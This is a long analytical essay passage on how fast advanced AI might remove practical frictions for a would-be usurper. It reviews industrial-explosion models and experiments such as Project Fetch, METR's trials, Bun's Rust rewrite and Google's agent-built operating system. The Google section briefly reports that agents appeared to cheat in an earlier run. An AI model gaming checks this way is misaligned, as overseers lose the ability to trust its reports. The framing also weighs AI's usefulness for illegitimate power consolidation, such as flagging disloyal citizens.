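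Verifying whether a bridge design will hold is a cognitive friction, since enough good engineers could settle it on paper. Verification becomes a social friction when someone needs to know whether the checkers are honest, because the checkers' own assurances can't establish that. This is a serious problem for a usurper, who has reason to distrust both the experts he inherited and an AI that somebody else trained, and who may be unable to evaluate either.

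### Machines that build machines

All these ceilings rise if the physical input can also grow quickly. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) describes how that might happen, but they call it a rough research note and don't have much confidence in its methods.

Their industrial explosion begins with AI directing human workers. People would wear phones or other sensors, and AI would watch them, advise them as they worked, and use the data to rearrange whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors. Studies suggest that a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, so good direction might double output per worker. Leading firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better organisation might triple it. Office workers whose jobs had gone to AI could move into manual work, which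 might double output again. The product is 12, which they round to about ten.

The multiplication probably counts some gains more than once, because leading firms owe part of their advantage to better workers and better equipment. Extra workers also need equipment to use. A steelworks running near capacity won't make ten times as much steel because its staff have better instructions, and doubling the staff would add little. Tenfold looks more like an upper estimate for industries with idle equipment than a forecast for all industries. Davidson and Hadshar say that this stage needs no new hardware and could in principle spread quickly, but that human adaptability and regulation would affect the speed. They don't estimate the size of either effect.

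This stage would make a ruler more dependent on workers, because more people would work in factories and production would depend on their following instructions from a device that records everything they do. Workers who resented him could wear the sensors and still work slowly.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long a fully automated industry would take to double the number of robots, assuming today's physical technology and unlimited cheap AI to control it. One method starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 added value equal to a little under half of its physical capital. If all of that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. They suppose that AI control might shorten this by a factor of two to four, giving a doubling time of a year or less.

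Their other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of a very good worker might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. It costs perhaps $100,000 to make, so it would pay for itself in about five months. They then lengthen the estimate to one or two years, because such rapid growth would require new factories, which currently take a year or two to build. Finally, they shorten it to about a year to allow for cheaper engineering and management.

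Both methods assume that robots can already do any manual job, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar's own estimate varies from "on the order of a year" in their main text to "a few years" at the end of their appendix. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years, which suggests that demand alone can make a single product grow nearly as fast as the one-year estimate. Later doublings could come faster as manufacturers gained experience, eventually in weeks or days if the growth of fruit-fly and rat populations is a guide to what is physically possible. That comparison concerns an ultimate limit, so it can't be used to estimate growth in a ruler's first five years.

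### The input-output estimate

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, replaces these broad ratios with detailed US government data. He uses the 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and companion tables that list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made, using a method that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann.

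In an economy that makes only machines, if $100 worth of machines can make $60 worth of new ones a year, after replacing worn-out parts, and each new machine starts work immediately, the stock doubles in about 14 months. With 402 industries, the calculation also has to find the best mix, because making steel takes electricity and making generators takes steel. Binder finds a doubling time of about a year. He argues that human economies grow far more slowly because new factories are useless without new workers, who can't be manufactured.

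The technical version, Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives the effect of each added cost. These figures assume that plants run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation.

| Costs included | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing equipment replace labour at estimated cost | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuels become twice as costly | 0.70 | 1.0 |
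| New equipment takes a month to start work, new structures six months | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Households consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The model treats labour only as a cost. It assumes that each robot costs $30,000 and that AI can already operate it in any job. If robots and computing cost ten times the central estimate and plants run their present hours, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. Uncertainty about prices therefore matters less than uncertainty about whether such robots will work at all.

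Construction lags slow growth but don't stop it. Binder assumes a six-month lag for structures, partly because builders commit materials gradually, so the average material is tied up for only about half the construction time. The fastest recent factories have gone up in about six months, though most take one to two years. If he raises the lag on structures to two years and keeps everything else as in the table's second row, the economy still doubles in about 1.4 years.

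The calculation doesn't treat regulation separately. According to a summary of Binder's podcast interview with Forethought, the yearly doubling would survive heavy regulation. This is plausible if regulation means slow permits, which have the same effect as a longer construction lag, but the claim doesn't cover refused permits. Binder argues that refusals wouldn't last, because builders would move to another US state or country, and the places that gave permission would soon be far richer and better armed. A usurper might well be among those who allowed construction.

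A yearly doubling applies to an economy already made up mostly of construction, machinery and metals, and no country has one. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the change from today's American economy, with 71 sectors and present living standards protected. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest, and he treats them as the best single measure of the economy's size. Although Binder assumes that automation is complete on the first day, utilities take four to five years to double, given construction lags and plausible saving. In one typical case the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

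Reinvesting more than about 70% of output barely helps, because by then the supply of capital goods is the limit. Seizing existing buildings and equipment to demolish or convert them doesn't help much either. In Binder's model, it saves a planner a few months at most, because most capital is either housing or already in use making things people need.

However, a ruler may not need the economy to double. In Binder's model the number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within the first few years, and a force to guard a capital might need a few hundred thousand of them. How quickly a ruler could build such a force depends on how soon the first robot factories open and whether their suppliers can deliver. The model is weakest on this point because it assumes a mature automated economy from the start. Binder acknowledges that early construction could take longer while builders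 are still learning the techniques.

It also averages over whole industries, which can hide a shortage of one component. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced computer chips would be the main bottleneck because of their complex supply chain and long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that producers could compensate for long lead times by expanding output. But he said he hadn't investigated in detail and might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger sector. As in the customs example, a ten-month wait for one component delays the whole system, however little the component costs.

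American data may also make other countries look better placed than they are. The United States makes a wide range of machinery, and its existing foreign trade continues in Binder's transition. A usurper would start with a disadvantage if his country imported its machine tools or its suppliers imposed sanctions. Binder considers a few years of slow diffusion negligible when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but those years could be the entire period in which a new ruler consolidates power.

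### If people must still do one task in twenty

Jones and Tonetti suggest that a small set of tasks that can't be automated, the "weak links", could hold back everything else. Binder replies that people freed from the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. If humans still have to do one task in 20, all workers can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before it needs more of them. He expects that AI will probably have learned the last tasks by then.

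*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for AI research. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and is unlimited at those, output can reach (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what people could produce alone, where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With α at 0.95 and no substitution (σ = 0), the ceiling is 20, which matches Binder's figure. With σ at 0.5 it is 400, so his figure looks cautious if tasks can partly substitute for one another.

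Both results assume that anyone can do the remaining work. If the last task is inspecting welds in a reactor and only the present inspectors know how, then when σ is zero, output can grow only as fast as new people learn to inspect welds, whatever happens to the other 19 tasks. That takes time even if AI teaches them. Unless tasks can partly replace one another, an economy's ceiling lies between no growth and Binder's twentyfold, depending on how quickly people can retrain.

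The argument also concerns output, whereas a ruler cares about dependence. An economy that has grown twentyfold while people do one task in 20 still stops if those people stop. They would all do one sort of work, unlike today's more varied workforce, and a strike by them would do him far more damage than a strike does now. He would still have to pay them, though the larger economy would let him pay them well.

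### How long would a particular technology take?

Growth rates are a poor guide to when someone could build a specific technology. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, observes that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has estimated how long specific technologies would take to develop with such AI. Even if world income rose a hundredfold, that alone wouldn't show whether anyone had built molecular machines or starships.

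Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, defining it concretely, and estimating the time or resources needed under stated assumptions about the AI. These include how many copies run, how fast, and which robots they control. Researchers would vary the assumptions to see which ones change the answer. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, separate work by Binder on solar power, in which a simple system built by abundant robot labour could double in weeks.

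Epoch AI answers the objection that the future is too uncertain for such estimates by citing past successes. For example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it chose examples that worked. The examples also show that a design is possible, but not when it will exist. In Tsiolkovsky's case, engineers still had to build and test the engines during those four decades.

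Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by suggesting that one can start with a billion AIs as good as the best human experts. If those could build something within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, people would at least know what they disagreed about. The method gives an upper limit on the time needed, so it can more easily show that a friction is removable than that it isn't.

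The same procedure would suit a ruler's problem better than any of the growth models. A useful estimate would name a task, such as guarding 300 government buildings without human soldiers, and list the robots, chips and factories already in the country. It would then trace the critical path from the first order to the last delivery, with and without a plan that avoids the slowest step. Epoch AI's only example concerns energy. Binder's growth rates come closest to such an estimate, but they cover whole industries.

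## Experiments in which AI did or assisted practical work

Experiments can measure how much time good thinking saves, at least on small jobs. Researchers usually buy the machines, get permission and pay the participants before timing begins, so most of the remaining delay comes from not knowing how to do the task.

### Connecting to a robot and controlling it

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in August 2025 in which eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none with much experience of robots, were asked to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The organisers split them at random into two teams of four and let only one team use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Each team first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller. Then they had to connect their own computers to it, get data from its camera and its lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance),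 write a program to drive it, and use that program to bring back the ball. In the last phase the robot had to find and fetch the ball without anyone steering it.

The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its most striking advantage was in connecting to the robot. There are several ways to connect, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method too early and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave them a hint. Most of the morning's delay was cognitive friction, since the robot worked throughout and the team lacked only information.

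Claude was less useful for some other tasks. The team without it wrote a control program and plotted the robot's position sooner. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of which was a distraction. Its members had almost solved the position problem, except that their coordinates were flipped, when they switched to a different approach. That failed, and they went back and fixed the original.

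Claude couldn't have done the work alone in 2025, because Opus 4.1, the model at the time, also got stuck on the connection. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports a second phase in which a newer model, Opus 4.7, attempted five of the programming tasks three times without a human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task.

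| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| All five tasks | not finished | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 was 37.7 times as fast as the team without Claude and 18.9 times as fast as the team with it. But it didn't fetch the ball, because it controlled the ball poorly after moving the robot behind it and knocking it towards the starting point. People using the manufacturer's controller had fetched the ball with some practice, because they could see it going off course and adjust their next movement. Neither human team had managed to write a program that fetched the ball.

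Integration was therefore almost instant, but physical control still failed. The robot was good enough for the task, because one of Anthropic's researchers, who had more robotics experience than the volunteers, wrote a program that made it fetch the ball. The failure therefore wasn't a physical friction in the strict sense. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could very probably write such a program too, given more time and supporting software. Engineers in a sealed room could send out a first draft of the program, but somebody would have to try it on a real ball and tell them what happened.

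This was a small experiment, with two teams on one day, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Its staff use Claude daily and felt disoriented without it, which probably widened the gap between the teams. A professional roboticist would also have connected faster than either team, so the 37-fold figure compares Opus 4.7 with beginners. The experiment can't show how much superhuman AI would add, because it could save at most another nine and a half minutes on those four tasks. Nobody tried to stop the teams from connecting, whereas a ruler's engineers might face a police database whose administrator has changed the passwords and left.

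Robots can learn finer control if people set up the practice for them. In *ENPIRE* (2026), Xiao, Xie and colleagues at Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley gave coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) from three companies control of real two-armed robots. People first helped the agents build software that reset the scene and judged whether each attempt had worked. The agents then ran trials and rewrote the control software on their own. They reached a 99% success rate on jobs such as sorting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie, although the robot could retry up to a limit of eight. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, all three agents succeeded in simulation but two failed on the real robot, where friction and movement varied between attempts.

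Going from one robot to eight cut the time for the block task from roughly five hours to two. By Amdahl's law, that is the gain to expect if about 30% of the work could not be shared. The gain was limited partly because the agents spent more of their time reading one another's work while each robot stood idle for longer, and faster AI would shorten that. The imbalance between computing and movement was even larger in *Labference* (2026), a set of tests for laboratory robots, where each trial of a weighing task took about 30 minutes of computing and 50 seconds of movement. Faster AI could cut such a trial to about a minute. These were tabletop tasks on robots that had already been bought and installed.

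### Programmers in code they know

The robot dog was new to everyone who worked on it, whereas the people who maintain a government's old payroll system know its oddities. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in a setting comparable to the payroll system. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had each worked for about five years on a large open-source project, meaning software whose code anyone may read and help to improve. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI.

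In a randomized experiment by Becker and colleagues, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Beforehand they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The programmers defined each task before it was randomly assigned, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting up the work or writing longer code. The result is dated, since they mostly used Claude models from early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned that it did not imply anything about later systems or other kinds of programming. But it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time AI saves them.

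METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both ranges of uncertainty include no saving. By then, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. It believes the true saving is probably larger, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. It now also uses surveys, which it describes as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence.

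A person directed the AI in both trials and remained responsible for the result, so the trials measure how fast people work with an assistant, including the time they spend reading its suggestions. They can't show how long a system that needed no supervision would take to change a million lines of old code, or whether the people who depend on that code would accept the changes without reading them.

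### Laboratories run by AI

Laboratory work involves handling and waiting as well as thinking, so it shows better than programming does what still takes time once the thinking is fast. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a Boston laboratory where robots carry out experiments sent to them as software. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked the model to find a cheaper mixture for making a protein without growing living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch.

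After six rounds in six months and about 36,000 mixtures, the best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published recipe, which cost $698. Only two of the 480 sample plates that GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws. But Ginkgo's staff did much of the work. They wrote all the instructions that coordinated the instruments, prepared and loaded the materials, and tested by hand some solutions that the robots were dispensing unevenly.

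Little of the delay came from the reactions themselves. Each batch usually had to react for 20 hours, so six rounds in sequence needed at least five days. The last three rounds took two months, or about three weeks each, and most of that time must have gone on other things, such as running dozens of plates through shared equipment. When the laboratory was busy, even the reaction time could stretch to 30 hours. Better designs might have cut the number of rounds, and better planning might have shortened the queues, but past some point the laboratory would have needed more machines to go faster. GPT-5 also suggested enzymes that might have lowered the cost, but the team couldn't use most of them because no supplier sold them.

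It isn't clear how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the team gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. At about the same time, the team also improved two of the main ingredients. The saving is relative to a published recipe, not to what human scientists could have achieved with the same robots in six months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that the work still needed experienced operators. Both companies have a commercial interest in the method.

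*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that compared a language model with a standard statistical optimiser at choosing the next test. A robot mixed dyes to match a target colour in six unattended runs of 48 rounds each. The language model reached the target in fewer rounds. This fits Krueger's view that good judgement reduces the number of trials. But each round took only about five minutes, and a bad choice wasted only a little dye.

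Language models did much worse when each choice tied up resources for a long time. *SlowLab* (2026) tests AI agents on a year of irreversible plant-growing experiments. Three cheap models settled near a standard grower's settings and earned 4 to 5.60 euros less per square metre than a simple method that used no language model. They planted everything in two batches, so the readings they took during a season never changed what they planted. A more capable model might plan better, but even the simple method gained nothing from readings taken before the harvest.

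Writing instrument instructions, as Ginkgo's staff did, looks like work AI could take over. Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026), in *From Prompts to Protocols*, built an agent that sets up automated experiments from a plain-language request, and it succeeded at the first attempt 97% of the time. They tested it in three simulated laboratories, however, and the block-pushing robots show how much can go wrong in moving from simulation to real equipment. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that automated laboratories existed before language models and depend on robotics, instruments and databases that the models do not replace.

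### Beginners and unwritten skill

A usurper whose technicians walk out might replace them with loyal beginners directed by AI. Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion also starts with AI directing human workers. The research group Active Site ran the largest test of something similar, in a biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to find out whether AI makes dangerous laboratory skills easier to acquire. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half, chosen at random, had the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

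Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which were the main measure of success. With so few successes, the trial couldn't reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts had overestimated both groups, forecasting success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it.

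The other results slightly favour AI. Participants who had it did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

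Many people would attribute the poor results to tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by practice and can't get from text. One finding that supports this is that both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration conveys some laboratory skills better than reading does. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

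Other findings fit that explanation less well. Specialists expected growing cells to depend more than any other task on skills passed on by a mentor, yet 55% of the participants without AI managed it. AI also seemed to help most on this task, raising success to 69% and saving about six days. AI failed more clearly on a task that required choosing the right DNA fragments and materials, where the models often gave wrong answers. A better model could avoid those reasoning mistakes without doing any physical work. The failures in the trial therefore had at least two causes, and too few people finished to show how much each contributed.

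The choice of models matters for the same reason. Participants used the best systems of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make far fewer errors in this kind of analysis. Four in ten participants who had AI never showed it a photograph of their work. An AI that watched through a camera and corrected them while they worked might do more of what YouTube did, but the trial didn't test that. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. Its participants wanted to succeed and could try as often as they liked, whereas a beginner in a power station's control room may get only one attempt.

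### Planning deliveries and operations

Planning a supply chain is almost entirely thinking, so it is a good test of how much better planning can achieve. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much beer to order from the next in line. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. Human players tend to panic when they run short, so a small change in demand grows into large swings at the factory.

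Long and colleagues gave each role to an AI agent and compared the results with those of more than 100 students from 12 classes at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Over 30 games, the best arrangement cut average costs by as much as 80%. It used a small model with carefully written instructions and limits on what the agents could order. The agents also shared data through a central coordinator. Players in the ordinary game can't talk to one another, so some of the gain may come from sharing information rather than better reasoning. Real suppliers would have to agree to share such information.

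The agents were also erratic. The same model facing the same demand could place quite different orders from one run to the next, and the differences grew over time and towards the factory end of the chain. Sampling the model repeatedly didn't eliminate the problem, which suggests that many copies of one system may not be a reliable check on each other. Extra training on simulated supply chains and firm limits on orders helped much more. The beer took just as long to arrive in every version, and the game doesn't include disruptions such as driver strikes or closed borders.

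*Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant that the Chinese retailer JD.com used to analyse sales and draft plans for its network of thousands of warehouses. The paper reports that weekly data processing and analysis took about 40% less time, and that the rate at which the company could fill orders from stock rose by 2–3%. The figures come from the company, which employs several of the researchers, and the stock figure compares the company only with its own earlier performance. The results suggest that at a retailer which already plans well, much faster analysis improves stock availability only slightly. A badly run state supply office might gain a lot more.

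Armed forces are running similar tests on battle plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes an American experiment in which AI produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. In a later experiment, DASH 3, the U.S. Air Force evaluated its own programme and reported that AI systems produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable. It reported that human staff took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable.

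If the later figures hold up, the error rate that made human checking necessary fell a great deal between the two experiments, and a ruler could plan an operation with far fewer staff officers who might refuse or leak the plan. The 18 minutes he saves matter when aircraft are already in the air, but much less if the crews haven't decided whether to obey him.

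## Firms' records and surveys of AI at work

Companies' records cover months of ordinary work with AI, so they include delays that short experiments leave out, such as waiting for a colleague to approve a change or for customers to want the product. But companies choose what to publish, and some of them sell AI. The record that best supports Krueger's reply describes a software rewrite in May 2026.

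### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Its original language, Zig, leaves programmers to release memory themselves. When they forgot to do so, or did it twice, Bun leaked memory or crashed. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these mistakes before a program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), Bun's original author, describes directing copies of Claude to translate all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, during which they couldn't have fixed bugs or added features. Without AI, he would never have started the rewrite and would have gone on fixing crashes one at a time.

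Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other copies worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once. Two more copies reviewed each piece of work without seeing the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Claude wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked at first. Copies fixed the errors that stopped the code from running, and then the failing tests. Within two days of the first full test run, failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

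The task suited AI unusually well. The old program already defined what the new one had to do, so nobody had to agree on a design. Bun's tests were written in a different language from Bun itself, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version. They made more than a million checks on each main operating system. A copy of Claude could therefore find out whether it had made a mistake without asking anyone. Sumner also knew the code and could accept the result himself. The copies still needed supervision. About two minutes into the main run, they began discarding one another's unsaved work, and Sumner had them change their instructions.

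Finishing in 11 days also left little time for the old version to change, which can delay slower rewrites. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an article in The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, explains that a rewrite expected to take nine months can take 18 or more, because colleagues keep adding features to the old version and the engineers doing the rewrite then have to add them to the new one.

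Sumner added the Rust code to Bun's main version on 14 May but didn't yet trust it enough to release it. By 8 July he knew of 19 things that the new code had broken, and his team had fixed them all. Most of these bugs came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Another came from a temporary number that Claude had left in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the lower limit. The AI reviewers had missed the number, but an expert reading the code could have noticed it, so the delay in finding it was cognitive.

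Outsiders have confirmed parts of the account. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found in July that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was already running on Bun's Rust version. Prisma, a software company that runs customers' programs on Bun, repeated a test in which the old version used more and more memory until the system shut it down. The Rust version's memory use stayed flat. But Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used an Anthropic model before it was released. The estimate of a year for human engineers is also Sumner's own.

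Bun (2026) published the first stable release in Rust on 20 August, 14 weeks after Sumner accepted the code. An update two weeks later fixed 202 issues, though the total doesn't separate out faults caused by the translation. If a human rewrite would also have needed 14 weeks between acceptance and release, AI cut the whole project from about 66 weeks to 16, making it about four times faster, while the translation alone was 33 times faster. The fourfold figure probably understates the gain, because Claude Code adopted the new version after only five weeks and the stable release also contained many unrelated features.

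A government that wanted to replace an old payroll program could use much of the same method. Its engineers could run both programs on past records and compare the payments, and they would need payroll clerks only where the clerks had been correcting the old program's results by hand. A new system for deciding which citizens are disloyal would be much harder to build this way, because there is no old program to match and nobody can write a million automatic tests of disloyalty.

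### An operating system for $916

Also in May 2026, Google (2026) announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system, the software that manages a computer's memory, files and devices. The system could run the game FreeDoom. According to Google, the work took a single prompt and $916.92 in computing charges.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, found too little evidence to test Google's announcement. The "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, and Google did not say how many attempts it had taken to write. Agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run, and Google's team then added safeguards and started again. Google did not report how many runs it made, or whether anyone restarted, approved or repaired anything in the last one. Toy operating systems are a common student exercise with public solutions,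 but Google reported no check for copied code. It did not release the prompt, the code or the logs.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, are among these critics, but their objections concern omissions in Google's post, which anyone can check. Rabanser and colleagues still count the project as evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. A reader of their newsletter replied that the missing information makes even that conclusion hard to support. The reader's objection seems fair, since one successful run doesn't show how often agents got stuck in other runs.

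The $916 also excludes the time of the people who wrote the prompt. If they spent weeks on its thousands of lines, they may have done much of the expert thinking themselves. In Bun's case, the old program served as the instructions, and anyone can inspect and use the result.

### From written code to working products

Most programming consists of changing existing software, and hundreds of people may be changing the same code at once. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured by the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging adds it to the main version, usually after a colleague has reviewed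 it.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Because other things at the company also changed during that period, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose use had not changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the estimated increase ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

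Output barely changed when the officer announced the target, but it rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept rising over the following months. The company was already in favour of AI and put no limit on spending, so a ruler who ordered every ministry to use AI could hardly expect more. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in collections of code begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the estimate was not clearly different from zero. The newer collections also use more modern technology, which may explain part of the gap. But a ruler would inherit mostly old systems, and the smaller gain in older code fits the controlled trial in which AI slowed down programmers working on mature code they knew well.

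Checking the changes became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers left written comments on 39% of pull requests before the number of pull requests rose and on 21% afterwards, and approved about half without comment throughout. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than the same developer's other changes of similar size.

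The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that this measure does not capture unnoticed defects or code that becomes harder to maintain.

Code review involves both cognitive and social friction. A good enough AI could take over the cognitive work of finding faults. But reviewers also learn how the code works and share responsibility for it, and the delay this causes lasts until the people in charge agree to do without those benefits. At this company they increasingly agreed. By the end of the study, about a third of pull requests had no human review, and the company had recently begun approving some changes automatically.

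Reviewers of open-source projects also seem to be checking less, though the evidence is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests from people working with AI closed without an explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code had theirs approved faster than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations. The human review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests than for others, but the gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. A regime that stopped reviewing its own code would work faster, but a hostile programmer would have fewer people to get past.

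Approval is one of several stages between writing code and having someone use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared their output over the following months. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task alone. The table shows the increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

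| Output | Autocomplete | Plus agents working alongside | Plus agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 970% | 1,628% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 145% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 77% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 39% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 30% | not measured |

Each column adds the gain from one kind of tool to the column before, which assumes that a developer who uses several tools gets the full benefit of each. Demirer and colleagues summarise the result as 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. This slightly overstates the gap, because the 180% includes agents working alone, whose effect on releases they could not measure. When both figures cover the same tools, commits rose by 145% and releases by 30%. The release figures are also uncertain. Users of Claude Code released 29% more software, while users of two other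 agents that work alongside the developer released almost no more than before.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links, since people still have to combine, check and publish what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. At that value, Kording and Marinescu's formula puts a low ceiling on output. Demirer and colleagues' model has several stages with different weights, so that ceiling doesn't apply exactly, but writing more code soon stops helping in their model too.

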